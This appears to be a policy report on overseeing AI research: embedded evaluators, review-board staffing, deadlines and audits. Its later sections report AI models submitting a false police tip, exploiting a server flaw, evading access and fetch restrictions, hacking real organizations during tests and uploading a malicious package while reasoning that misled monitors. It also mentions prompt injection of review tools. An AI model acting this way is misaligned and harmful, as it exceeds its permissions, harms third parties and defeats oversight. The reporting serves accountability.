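Ordinary ethics committees are more independent of AI companies, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many lack the expertise to review AI research. A dispute over one of Anthropic's risk reports shows what these committees might miss. In February 2026, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the models.

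METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not support it. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

A good statistician could have found the problems with the survey, but the last objection required some knowledge of how AI research works. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in some key fields. A typical IRB could not have run those tests, so it would have had to accept a weak argument or reject a correct conclusion.

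### Letting evaluators into the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Evaluators who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company properly monitors internal use of the model.

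In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The terms vary a good deal, as three of the arrangements show.

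| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space, and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
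| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems right. The work could be useful, but a board should not count a contractor's help as independent review.

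OpenAI's terms give outside assessors much less access than an employee would have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other people.

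The restriction on conversations matters because employees often know which questions to ask. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

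IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though the company covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. But OpenAI's general policy, described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), is to offer all outside assessors compensation that never depends on their results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but a paid assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please it.

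Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company it evaluates for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

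METR has criticized Anthropic publicly, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to be critical. In May, it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Gyges has a stronger point about authority, because METR can publish its disagreement but can't make Anthropic act on it.

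None of the embedded evaluators approves experiments. This makes their conflicts of interest less dangerous, because readers can discount a report they distrust, while an experiment that was wrongly approved still goes ahead. If evaluators had the power to approve experiments, companies would have much more reason to choose friendly ones. OpenAI already has to approve the Transluce staff who join the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If a board with approval power is set up, a company under review should be able to raise a security concern about a reviewer, but the board should decide whether the concern is valid.

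### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Redactions can also leave the public dependent on the evaluator's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public for this assessment, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

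That is much broader than the terms Anthropic announced in October. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, those terms limit redactions to categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. Redactions can be less damaging. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

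A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. Pip White, who heads the company's UK office, refused on December 4 because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy justifies not publishing information but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a private copy by December 11.

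Byrne has the better argument if the committee can keep the report secure. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a review board, which can't judge an experiment from a summary. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than no one else seeing them, but the committee is still part of the organization under review. A government board should have a legal right to the unredacted version.

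### Five ways to staff a board

No source of reviewers is free of conflicts, but the conflicts differ.

| Reviewers | Expertise | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Government employees at market pay | Full-time specialists who could otherwise work for a frontier company | They may want a job there later, and the government may want its own country's companies to win |
| Company staff on secondment | Current knowledge of how frontier models are trained | Loyalty to their employer, or a chance to learn a rival's secrets |
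| Academics | Research methods and specialties such as virology | Companies may supply their grants, their computing and their students' jobs |
| A levy-funded pool, assigned at random | Experienced evaluation organizations | Friends in the industry, and hopes of working there |
| A part-time expert panel, as in the EU | A wide range of fields | Members' main jobs and consulting work |

Government salaries are the most obvious obstacle to the first option, but the cost of raising them is manageable. The board in the earlier example had 10,000 hours of reviewing time a year, which is about six full-time jobs. Paying each reviewer $1 million a year would cost $6 million, or about 4% of one $140 million training run. Salaries that high would be politically awkward and still wouldn't match the most valuable shareholdings, so the board would have to rely partly on people who care about the work.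 Reviewers should sell any shares in AI companies before they start.

Secondees know the most about current methods, but a cooling-off period before they start reviewing would weaken that advantage. After two years away from frontier research, they would have a weaker conflict of interest but would no longer know the latest techniques. A waiting period after the job is easier to justify because it doesn't affect what reviewers know while they are reviewing. The board could pay reviewers for a year after they left, on condition that they did not work for a company they had reviewed. For someone who served three years, this would raise the salary bill by a third.

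Keeping secondees away from their own employer's projects would not be enough, because they would then review its competitors' projects and see the kind of information that Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep from competitors. Secondees would be more useful teaching the board's permanent staff than reading applications.

Academics can have conflicts of interest too, though milder ones. A virology professor with no AI funding may be an excellent judge of whether a biology model is dangerous, even without knowing much about how to train one. A machine learning professor whose laboratory runs on computing time donated by a company is a worse choice, even if they are honest. The board should ask about such support as well as personal income, because a grant can matter more to a laboratory than a consulting fee does to the professor.

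Under a levy, every frontier developer would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign each company an evaluator at random. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a similar idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Because the experiment changed several things at once, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement, and a pollution reading is easier to recheck than an opinion about an AI experiment. The result is still good evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they inspect can't choose or pay them.

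The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, but officials decide how to respond. This arrangement suits part-time experts, who can notice a danger in their own field without following every project. An undetected conflict of interest also does less harm when someone else makes the decision.

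A board could combine these options by letting people with a stake in the work answer questions but not vote, as the Common Rule does with conflicted members. Its full-time employees would vote, along with a few academics without industry funding and at least one nonscientist. The company's engineers would explain the experiment, and evaluators from the levy-funded pool would check the explanation for accuracy. The engineers might still mislead the board if the evaluators missed an inaccuracy.

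### Could AI do the routine work?

AI tools could reduce the number of experts a board needs. A tool could check an application for missing answers, compare a proposed change with the limits of an approved program, or read experiment logs. Reviewing all 50,000 training runs in the earlier example would take a person 12,500 hours. If a tool flagged one run in 500, a person could review the 100 flagged runs in 25 hours.

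It is harder to find out what the tool missed. Suppose a reviewer also read 200 unflagged runs, which would take 50 hours, and found nothing wrong. The true rate of violations could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 750 runs a year. The board would learn more by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the tool caught.

Applicants might also learn to get past the tool by hiding instructions to it in a document or rewording a plan until it passes. The tool should therefore be able to send a project to a person but not to approve one that needs review, and the board should keep every draft an applicant submits.

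The most capable AI tools for review would probably come from the companies under review. This could cause problems even if a company didn't rig its model. A model trained largely on the company's own ideas about safety might rate the company's arguments too highly. If the tool ran on the company's servers, rivals' confidential plans would pass through them. The company could also update the model between reviews, and the same application might then get a different result without anyone on the board knowing why.

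A subtler danger arises when a company's current model helps review the next one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. If a model had this tendency, it would be an especially unreliable reviewer of the evidence about its successor.

The board could avoid most of this by running a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers. Such a model would be somewhat less capable, but checking a log against written limits doesn't require the best one. For harder checks, the board could use models from two companies and have a person look at anything either flagged. If each model missed 10% of violations independently, only 1% would get past both. But if one company had trained its model on the other's outputs, the two might miss nearly the same 10%, so the board should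 test them together on planted violations before relying on the second to catch what the first misses.

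## What should happen when the board misses its deadline?

A review board can become slow even if nobody on it wants delay. One remedy is a shot clock, a fixed period within which the reviewer must decide. Lawmakers then have to choose whether the work starts anyway, stays blocked, or goes to somebody else for a decision if the clock runs out.

### How a queue grows by itself

Applications arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to read than others. Reviewers run out of work in quiet weeks but can't save the spare hours for busy ones. A board with plenty of capacity soon clears the backlog from a busy week, while one with barely enough is still catching up when the next busy week arrives.

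The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who reads applications in order, with random arrivals and random reading times. The average time from submission to decision is

**1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

Suppose a board can handle 50 applications a month. If 40 arrive, the average time is a tenth of a month, or about three days. If 49 arrive, it is a whole month. The same model gives the share of applications that would take more than 30 days:

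| Arrivals per month | Average time | Share taking more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 days | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 45 | 6 days | 0.7% |
| 48 | 15 days | 14% |
| 49 | 30 days | 37% |

A default to proceed lets work start if the reviewer hasn't objected in time. The last column shows roughly how much work would start without a decision under this rule with a 30-day deadline. The true share would be somewhat lower, because applications that timed out would leave the queue and shorten it for the rest.

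With 49 applications arriving a month, reviewers would need to handle 59 a month, or 18% more than before, to bring the average wait back to three days by speed alone. Exempting nine trivial applications would have the same effect without rushing anyone, if they took as long to read as the others. Trivial applications are quicker to read, though, so exempting them frees less time. If each of the nine took a third of the average reading time, the average wait would fall from a month to about nine days.

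Real boards have several reviewers and often meet on fixed dates, so these figures won't exactly match any of them. But most queues get much longer as the workload approaches capacity, so a board that wants to be quick needs slack. With 40 arrivals, the reviewers in this example are idle a fifth of the time. Cutting those idle hours, which look wasteful in a budget, would bring back the long waits.

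### Rationing when AI writes the submissions

Academic conferences are already struggling with this problem because AI has made papers much easier to write. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to two similar conferences have since risen by 50% and 66%, and that ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The organizers feared that too many papers would leave no time for meaningful discussion, so they limited each author to five submissions for 2027. The STOC call for papers also requires a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each submission.

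The public list of STOC submissions nevertheless has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without the new rules, so the cap may have prevented an even larger increase. But a limit of five doesn't stop new authors from submitting, or someone who used to submit one paper from submitting three.

Other conferences consider whether authors review or are qualified to do so. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Organizers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author in 2027, but only one if none of a paper's authors has the publication record to qualify as a reviewer.

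A cap on applications would work badly for a review board. A rejected paper can go to another conference, but a project can't go ahead if the only board refuses to read its application. Developers would also have a reason to combine several projects into one large application. CVPR's approach is more useful because it asks people who submit papers to help review them. AI developers shouldn't review their own projects, but each could pay a fee to cover the time spent reviewing its applications.

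### What silence means in medical law

The best-known default to proceed applies to new drugs. Before testing one on people, a company usually has to send the FDA an application describing the drug and the planned trial. Under section 312.40 of the agency's regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner with the FDA's permission, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk.

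Once the FDA imposes a hold, its silence no longer allows the trial to proceed. The company can correct the problem and ask the agency to lift the hold, and the FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days. But under section 312.42, the company must wait until the agency tells it that the hold is over, even if the answer is late. Even without a hold, the FDA's silence isn't enough to start a trial, because at least one IRB must also approve it, and federal rules set no deadline for that approval.

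The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014, is more cautious about treating silence as a decision. When a trial will take place in several countries, one lead country assesses the main scientific questions for all of them, normally within 45 days of accepting the application as complete. Each country separately examines matters such as consent, and then has five days to announce its decision. If a country misses that deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes its decision under Article 8(6).

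Under this rule, usually called tacit approval, a country that stays silent adopts a judgment that another regulator has already made. If the lead country's assessment is late, there is no conclusion to adopt, and the trial has to wait. Applicants have deadlines too, and a company that doesn't answer the lead country's questions in time loses its application.

Missing a deadline sometimes has no effect on the application. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to help it hire reviewers, and the agency has agreed to target dates for deciding whether a drug may go on sale. The usual target is ten months for an ordinary new drug and six for a priority one, not counting an initial period for accepting the application. If the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market. The agency still has a strong reason to be on time, because Congress must renew the fee program every five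 years.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether those target dates affected drug safety. They found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines, then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
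|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be small or very large.

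FDA staff disputed the analysis and its underlying data in a letter to the same journal. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and maintained that their conclusion held. The original odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other coauthors, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

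Drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, since difficult drugs take longer to review. But drugs that ran past the deadline took even longer and did better, so the difficulty of the drugs probably explains only part of the pattern.

The finding matters for AI because nothing went ahead automatically when reviewers missed these deadlines. They apparently hurried anyway because lateness reflected badly on the agency. A board that blocked every overdue project could also rush its reviews if its managers were judged on punctuality or its funding depended on it. It would be safer to let reviewers extend a deadline when they can explain what they still need to find out.

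### How both sides game a clock

The easiest way for a reviewer to meet a deadline is to pause the clock. The FDA aims to decide most ordinary device clearances within 90 days, but it doesn't count days spent waiting for a company to answer questions. This waiting presumably accounts for part of the 162-day median for the AI devices it authorized in 2024. Questions are often necessary, but a reviewer who is behind can also ask one only to gain time. The EU's regulation limits this abuse by giving the lead country at most 31 extra days to ask its questions and consider the answers.

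A reviewer can also refuse at the last minute. Suppose a project may proceed if the board misses its deadline, and on day 29 a reviewer has read half of the application. A reviewer who lets it through will be blamed if something goes wrong, so they will probably object and cite insufficient information. The board then refuses a project that it would have approved late if there were no deadline. A board could detect this by checking whether refusals cluster in the last few days, and how many it later reversed without any change to the project.

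If research can proceed by default when the board misses its deadline, applicants can exploit the rule by flooding the board with applications. Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write 100 plausible applications and files them on the same day. A board that can read 50 a month would let at least half through unread. If one application was dangerous and the board chose which to read at random, the dangerous one would have about an even chance of escaping review, and the developer could try again the following month.

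The board could limit how many applications from one developer are under deadline at once, and let the developer decide which to send first. Unlike STOC's cap, this would delay the extra applications without refusing them. The review period should also start only when an application is complete, or a developer could file an empty form to reserve a date. But a board could then stall by repeatedly declaring applications incomplete. The EU gives the lead country ten days to check for completeness, and treats the application as complete if the country doesn't respond in that time.

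### What if the government is late to vet a model?

American proposals for vetting frontier models mostly leave open what happens when a review is late. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides a 30-day window before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The scheme is voluntary, so the order doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a model if the government hasn't finished in time.

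The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that release wouldn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no provision for unfinished tests. In practice, the developer could proceed by default if the NSA ran out of time.

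The bill's penalty is less clear. A developer that skipped the access requirement would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it didn't, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the security guidance that follows testing. The fine might keep growing while the NSA worked on the guidance, so a delay by the agency could increase the penalty, although the bill describes the guidance as voluntary.

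The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary halt work on a dangerous model, sets time limits on the halt but no waiting period before release. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary can't issue a final order before that decision, so the halt would end on day 45 if the decision hadn't come by then. The secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order based on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

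These limits make it harder for an official to shut down a company's work indefinitely on a suspicion. But they could also let a developer resume dangerous work because the government was slow to hold a hearing. The bill protects developers less when they ask the secretary to lift an order. The secretary must answer within 14 days, but the clause doesn't end the order if the answer is late.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the government much less time to act without a court. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit that the plan doesn't specify. This is better for real emergencies because officials can keep a dangerous project stopped by filing on time.

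ARI takes the opposite approach when a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Development or release would stop until they resolved the dispute. The plan sets no deadline for this, so a regulator could block development or release indefinitely by continuing to disagree.

A deadline also does little good if officials can use another power to restrict a model. In June 2026, the government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 through an export control directive, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, calls this opaque and ad hoc, and notes that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to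 restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some uses of other powers, though an official might still use them by citing a different reason.

Sexton wants mandatory vetting with time-bound, reversible decisions, but doesn't propose a number of days. Sexton does propose raising the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, from $15 million to at least $100 million. The queue example suggests that capacity is the right priority, because a strict deadline can only make a permanently overloaded agency choose between approving submissions unread and refusing them hastily.

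### When should silence mean yes?

The answer depends mostly on how likely an overdue project is to be dangerous. By the earlier formula, if the chance of danger is one in a million, a delay that costs $50,000 is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $100 billion. If the chance is one in six, as it was for projects the narrow screen flagged, the harm would need to exceed only $600,000.

If an ordinary IRB misses its deadline for reviewing a low-risk study, the study should therefore count as approved. Under this rule, a study whose expedited application waited 341 days at one medical institution could have started after, say, ten working days. Regulators would have to amend the Common Rule first.

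An AI board would need few defaults of this kind, because most projects would be exempt and never enter its queue. But it could copy the EU's method for some routine steps. For example, if a specialist had read a minor change to an approved program and recommended accepting it, and only the panel chair's confirmation remained, the change could take effect if the chair didn't respond within five days.

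For the first review of anything on the closed list, silence should never be enough. The board could use these clocks instead:

| Stage | First deadline | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist check | 10 working days | A second specialist has 5 working days to decide |
| Full review | 45 days | The panel may take 15 more days if it gives written reasons; after that, a reserve panel has 20 days |

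The work would stay blocked during the delay. A late specialist check should go to another specialist, not straight to the panel, because otherwise slow specialists would fill the panel's schedule with harmless projects. The panel's written reasons for a delay should name the unanswered question and explain how the panel will answer it, so "we need more time" would not be enough. If the panel couldn't give such a reason, the project would go to the reserve panel on day 45.

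If projects stop by default when the board misses its deadline, the board can block a project by ignoring it. The reserve panel makes this harder, but it could also be late, so the board needs a reason to decide on time. It could refund the developer's fee when it misses a deadline and publish the number of overdue cases. The developer could also go to court, since American judges can already order federal agencies to act when they delay unreasonably. A judge should be able to order the board to decide, but not to approve the experiment.

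These penalties should apply when the board is silent, not when it takes a justified extension. Otherwise reviewers would have the same reason to rush that may have affected FDA reviewers. The board could check for rushing by timing some of its planted test applications to come due during busy weeks and seeing whether reviewers miss more of the hidden dangers than they do in other weeks.

Delaying research is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. Suppose attackers are using a new AI model to break into hospitals, and a defensive team needs to train a similar model to learn how to stop them. People could die if the team had to wait 45 days for a review. The board should keep a few reviewers on call who can approve a narrow version of such work within 48 hours, on an isolated network and with a fixed end date. If those reviewers miss their deadline, the request should go immediately to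 a named senior official, who must approve or reject it.

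## When can audits afterwards replace approval beforehand?

In a retrospective audit, inspectors check work that researchers have already begun or finished, often a random sample of it, and penalize anyone who broke the rules. Researchers don't have to wait for approval before they start, and most would rarely meet an inspector. The drawback is that an audit may come too late to prevent harm.

### An alternative to asking permission

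The writer Jason Crawford (2023) argues that the review-and-approval model is broken. His examples include IRBs, the FDA, environmental impact statements and nuclear regulation. In each case, officials or courts made the rules stricter, and hardly anyone loosened them later because doing so would look careless about safety.

Crawford's main alternative is liability. Early in the 20th century, a change in the law made it easier for injured factory workers and their families to get compensation. This gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, and by Crawford's account injury rates eventually fell by about 90%. Factories probably changed in other ways over the same period, so liability may not explain the whole drop. Crawford also wants to know why building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have improved safety without seriously harming their industries, though he doesn't propose random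 audits of research.

Crawford's history of the FDA shows the danger of checking only afterwards. From 1906, federal officials could act against a drug company only after it had broken the law. In 1937, a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic relative of antifreeze without testing the product for toxicity. More than 100 people died. Hundreds of federal agents tracked down about 95% of the supply, and Crawford estimates that over 4,000 people might have died if patients had taken all of it. The following year, Congress required safety reviews before drugs could be sold. The recall worked as well as it did because agents could collect the bottles, but nobody can collect every copy of an AI model once its developer has posted it online.

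### What a 5% audit catches

Random audits can catch labs that habitually break the rules, but they will usually miss a single terrible experiment. Suppose auditors pick 5% of projects at random and recognize every violation in them. They would have a 5% chance of catching a lab with a violation in one project. If a lab had violations in 20 projects, the auditors would miss all of them with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so they would have a 64% chance of catching at least one. If they recognized only half of the violations in the projects they audited, these chances would fall to 2.5% and 40%.

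A fine deters someone who cares only about money if

**fine > gain / chance of being caught**

With a 5% audit rate, the fine has to exceed 20 times the gain.

The fine could be smaller if finding one violation led the auditors to check everything else the lab had done. A lab with 20 violations would then have a 64% chance of being fined for all of them, so a fine of about 1.6 times the gain from each would cancel its expected profit. A fine that size wouldn't deter a lab from breaking the rules only once or twice.

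Auditors can also concentrate on projects that look risky. Suppose 20,000 projects include 200 violations, and 150 of these are among the 2,000 projects at labs with a poor record. The auditors have time for 1,000 audits.

| How auditors choose | Violations found | Fine needed at labs with a poor record | Fine needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at random | 10 | 20 times the gain | 20 times the gain |
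| 800 at labs with a poor record, 200 elsewhere | About 61 | 2.5 times the gain | 90 times the gain |

Targeted audits find about six times as many violations, but the other labs may realize that they are very unlikely to be audited. The 200 random audits are still worth doing, because without them the auditors might never learn that they were targeting the wrong labs.

The history of IRBs suggests that it is a bad idea to rely on a few audits and enormous fines. Under the formula, auditing 1% of projects with a fine of 100 times the gain should deter people as well as auditing 20% with a fine of five times the gain, and it would cost much less. But the federal office that oversees IRBs inspects fewer than 1% of them a year, so at that rate the average board would go more than a century between visits. According to the AAUP, which represents American professors, this system lets Congress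 believe that someone is monitoring research without paying for a larger regulator. When federal officials did act, in the shutdowns that began in 1998, they made universities defensive.

A rare but ruinous penalty gives even honest researchers reason to fear every mistake. More frequent audits with modest fines would deter cheats about equally well while frightening honest researchers less.

### When no fine is large enough

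In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared two ways of controlling accidents: making people pay for the harm they cause, and regulating what they do beforehand. He identified four considerations for choosing between them, which lead to very different conclusions for two kinds of AI research.

| Consideration | Trial of a hiring tool | Model that designs more transmissible viruses |
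|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk better? | Usually the developer | The developer knows the model, but the government may know more about biological threats |
| Could the developer pay for the harm? | Usually | No |
| Might the developer escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes, if rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected | Quite possibly, since it may be impossible to trace an outbreak to the model |
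| What would it cost to administer? | A lot to review thousands of trials, less to handle the few that go wrong | Little to review a few dozen projects |

The second consideration matters most for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company worth $1 billion plans an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million. The company would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Shavell described this lack of incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

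One remedy is to require people to have enough assets or liability insurance before they do something risky (Shavell, 2005). That could work for hiring tools, but no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic.

A fine for breaking a rule is more useful here than a lawsuit because the size of the fine doesn't have to match the harm. If a company could gain $1 million by skipping containment, a 5% chance of a fine above $20 million should deter it, even if the experiment put a trillion dollars at risk. But the company must be able to pay the fine. A start-up with $5 million in assets and a 5% chance of being audited has an expected loss of at most $250,000, so no fine would deter a violation worth more than that.

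Fines also don't deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule or don't care about money. If audits deterred 19 out of 20 dangerous experiments, the remaining one would still go ahead, and if it caused a pandemic, no payment could undo the harm.

One weakness of prior approval is that regulators often know too little about the risk. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A board's approval should therefore not protect a company from lawsuits if the experiment goes wrong.

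### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's reviews of its own models show how late a check can come, even at a company that keeps detailed records. On July 18, 2026, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

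Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded it to them. The delay did little damage because the police had not received the tip. If the model had posted a dangerous file online, people would have had 72 days to copy it.

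The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit sending forms. An auditor who only compared the model's actions with its instructions might have found no violation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behavior. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Сизов, a review of the models' activity that began in July uncovered these cases.

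That month, Anthropic had also searched for models that had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company did this in response to an incident at OpenAI. The first scan, of about 141,000 records of test runs, found three incidents in which models had broken into real organizations' systems. But it missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

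Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A random sample would have been a poor substitute because the four incidents involved only seven test runs. Auditors who read a random 5% of the runs would have had a 30% chance of seeing any of those seven. For rare events in computer logs, it makes more sense to search everything automatically and have people check the search.

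Automated checks can be misled, though. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed this case because the reasoning misled them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Some checks on AI agents should therefore happen while the agents are working.

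### What would internal audit require?

All four break-ins happened in test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't. An auditor who had tried to open a web page from inside a few of them might have found the fault before any model did. Such audits can prevent harm because a safeguard can fail long before anything exploits the failure.

Many large companies already have an internal audit team that checks how they control risks and reports directly to the board of directors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out what such a team at an AI developer could examine:

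| Subject | What auditors would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can really do | Needs scarce specialists, and findings go out of date quickly |
| Systems | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | A company can have good policies that nobody carries out |

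The credit agency Equifax illustrates the last problem. It had written policies for handling security incidents but left known flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

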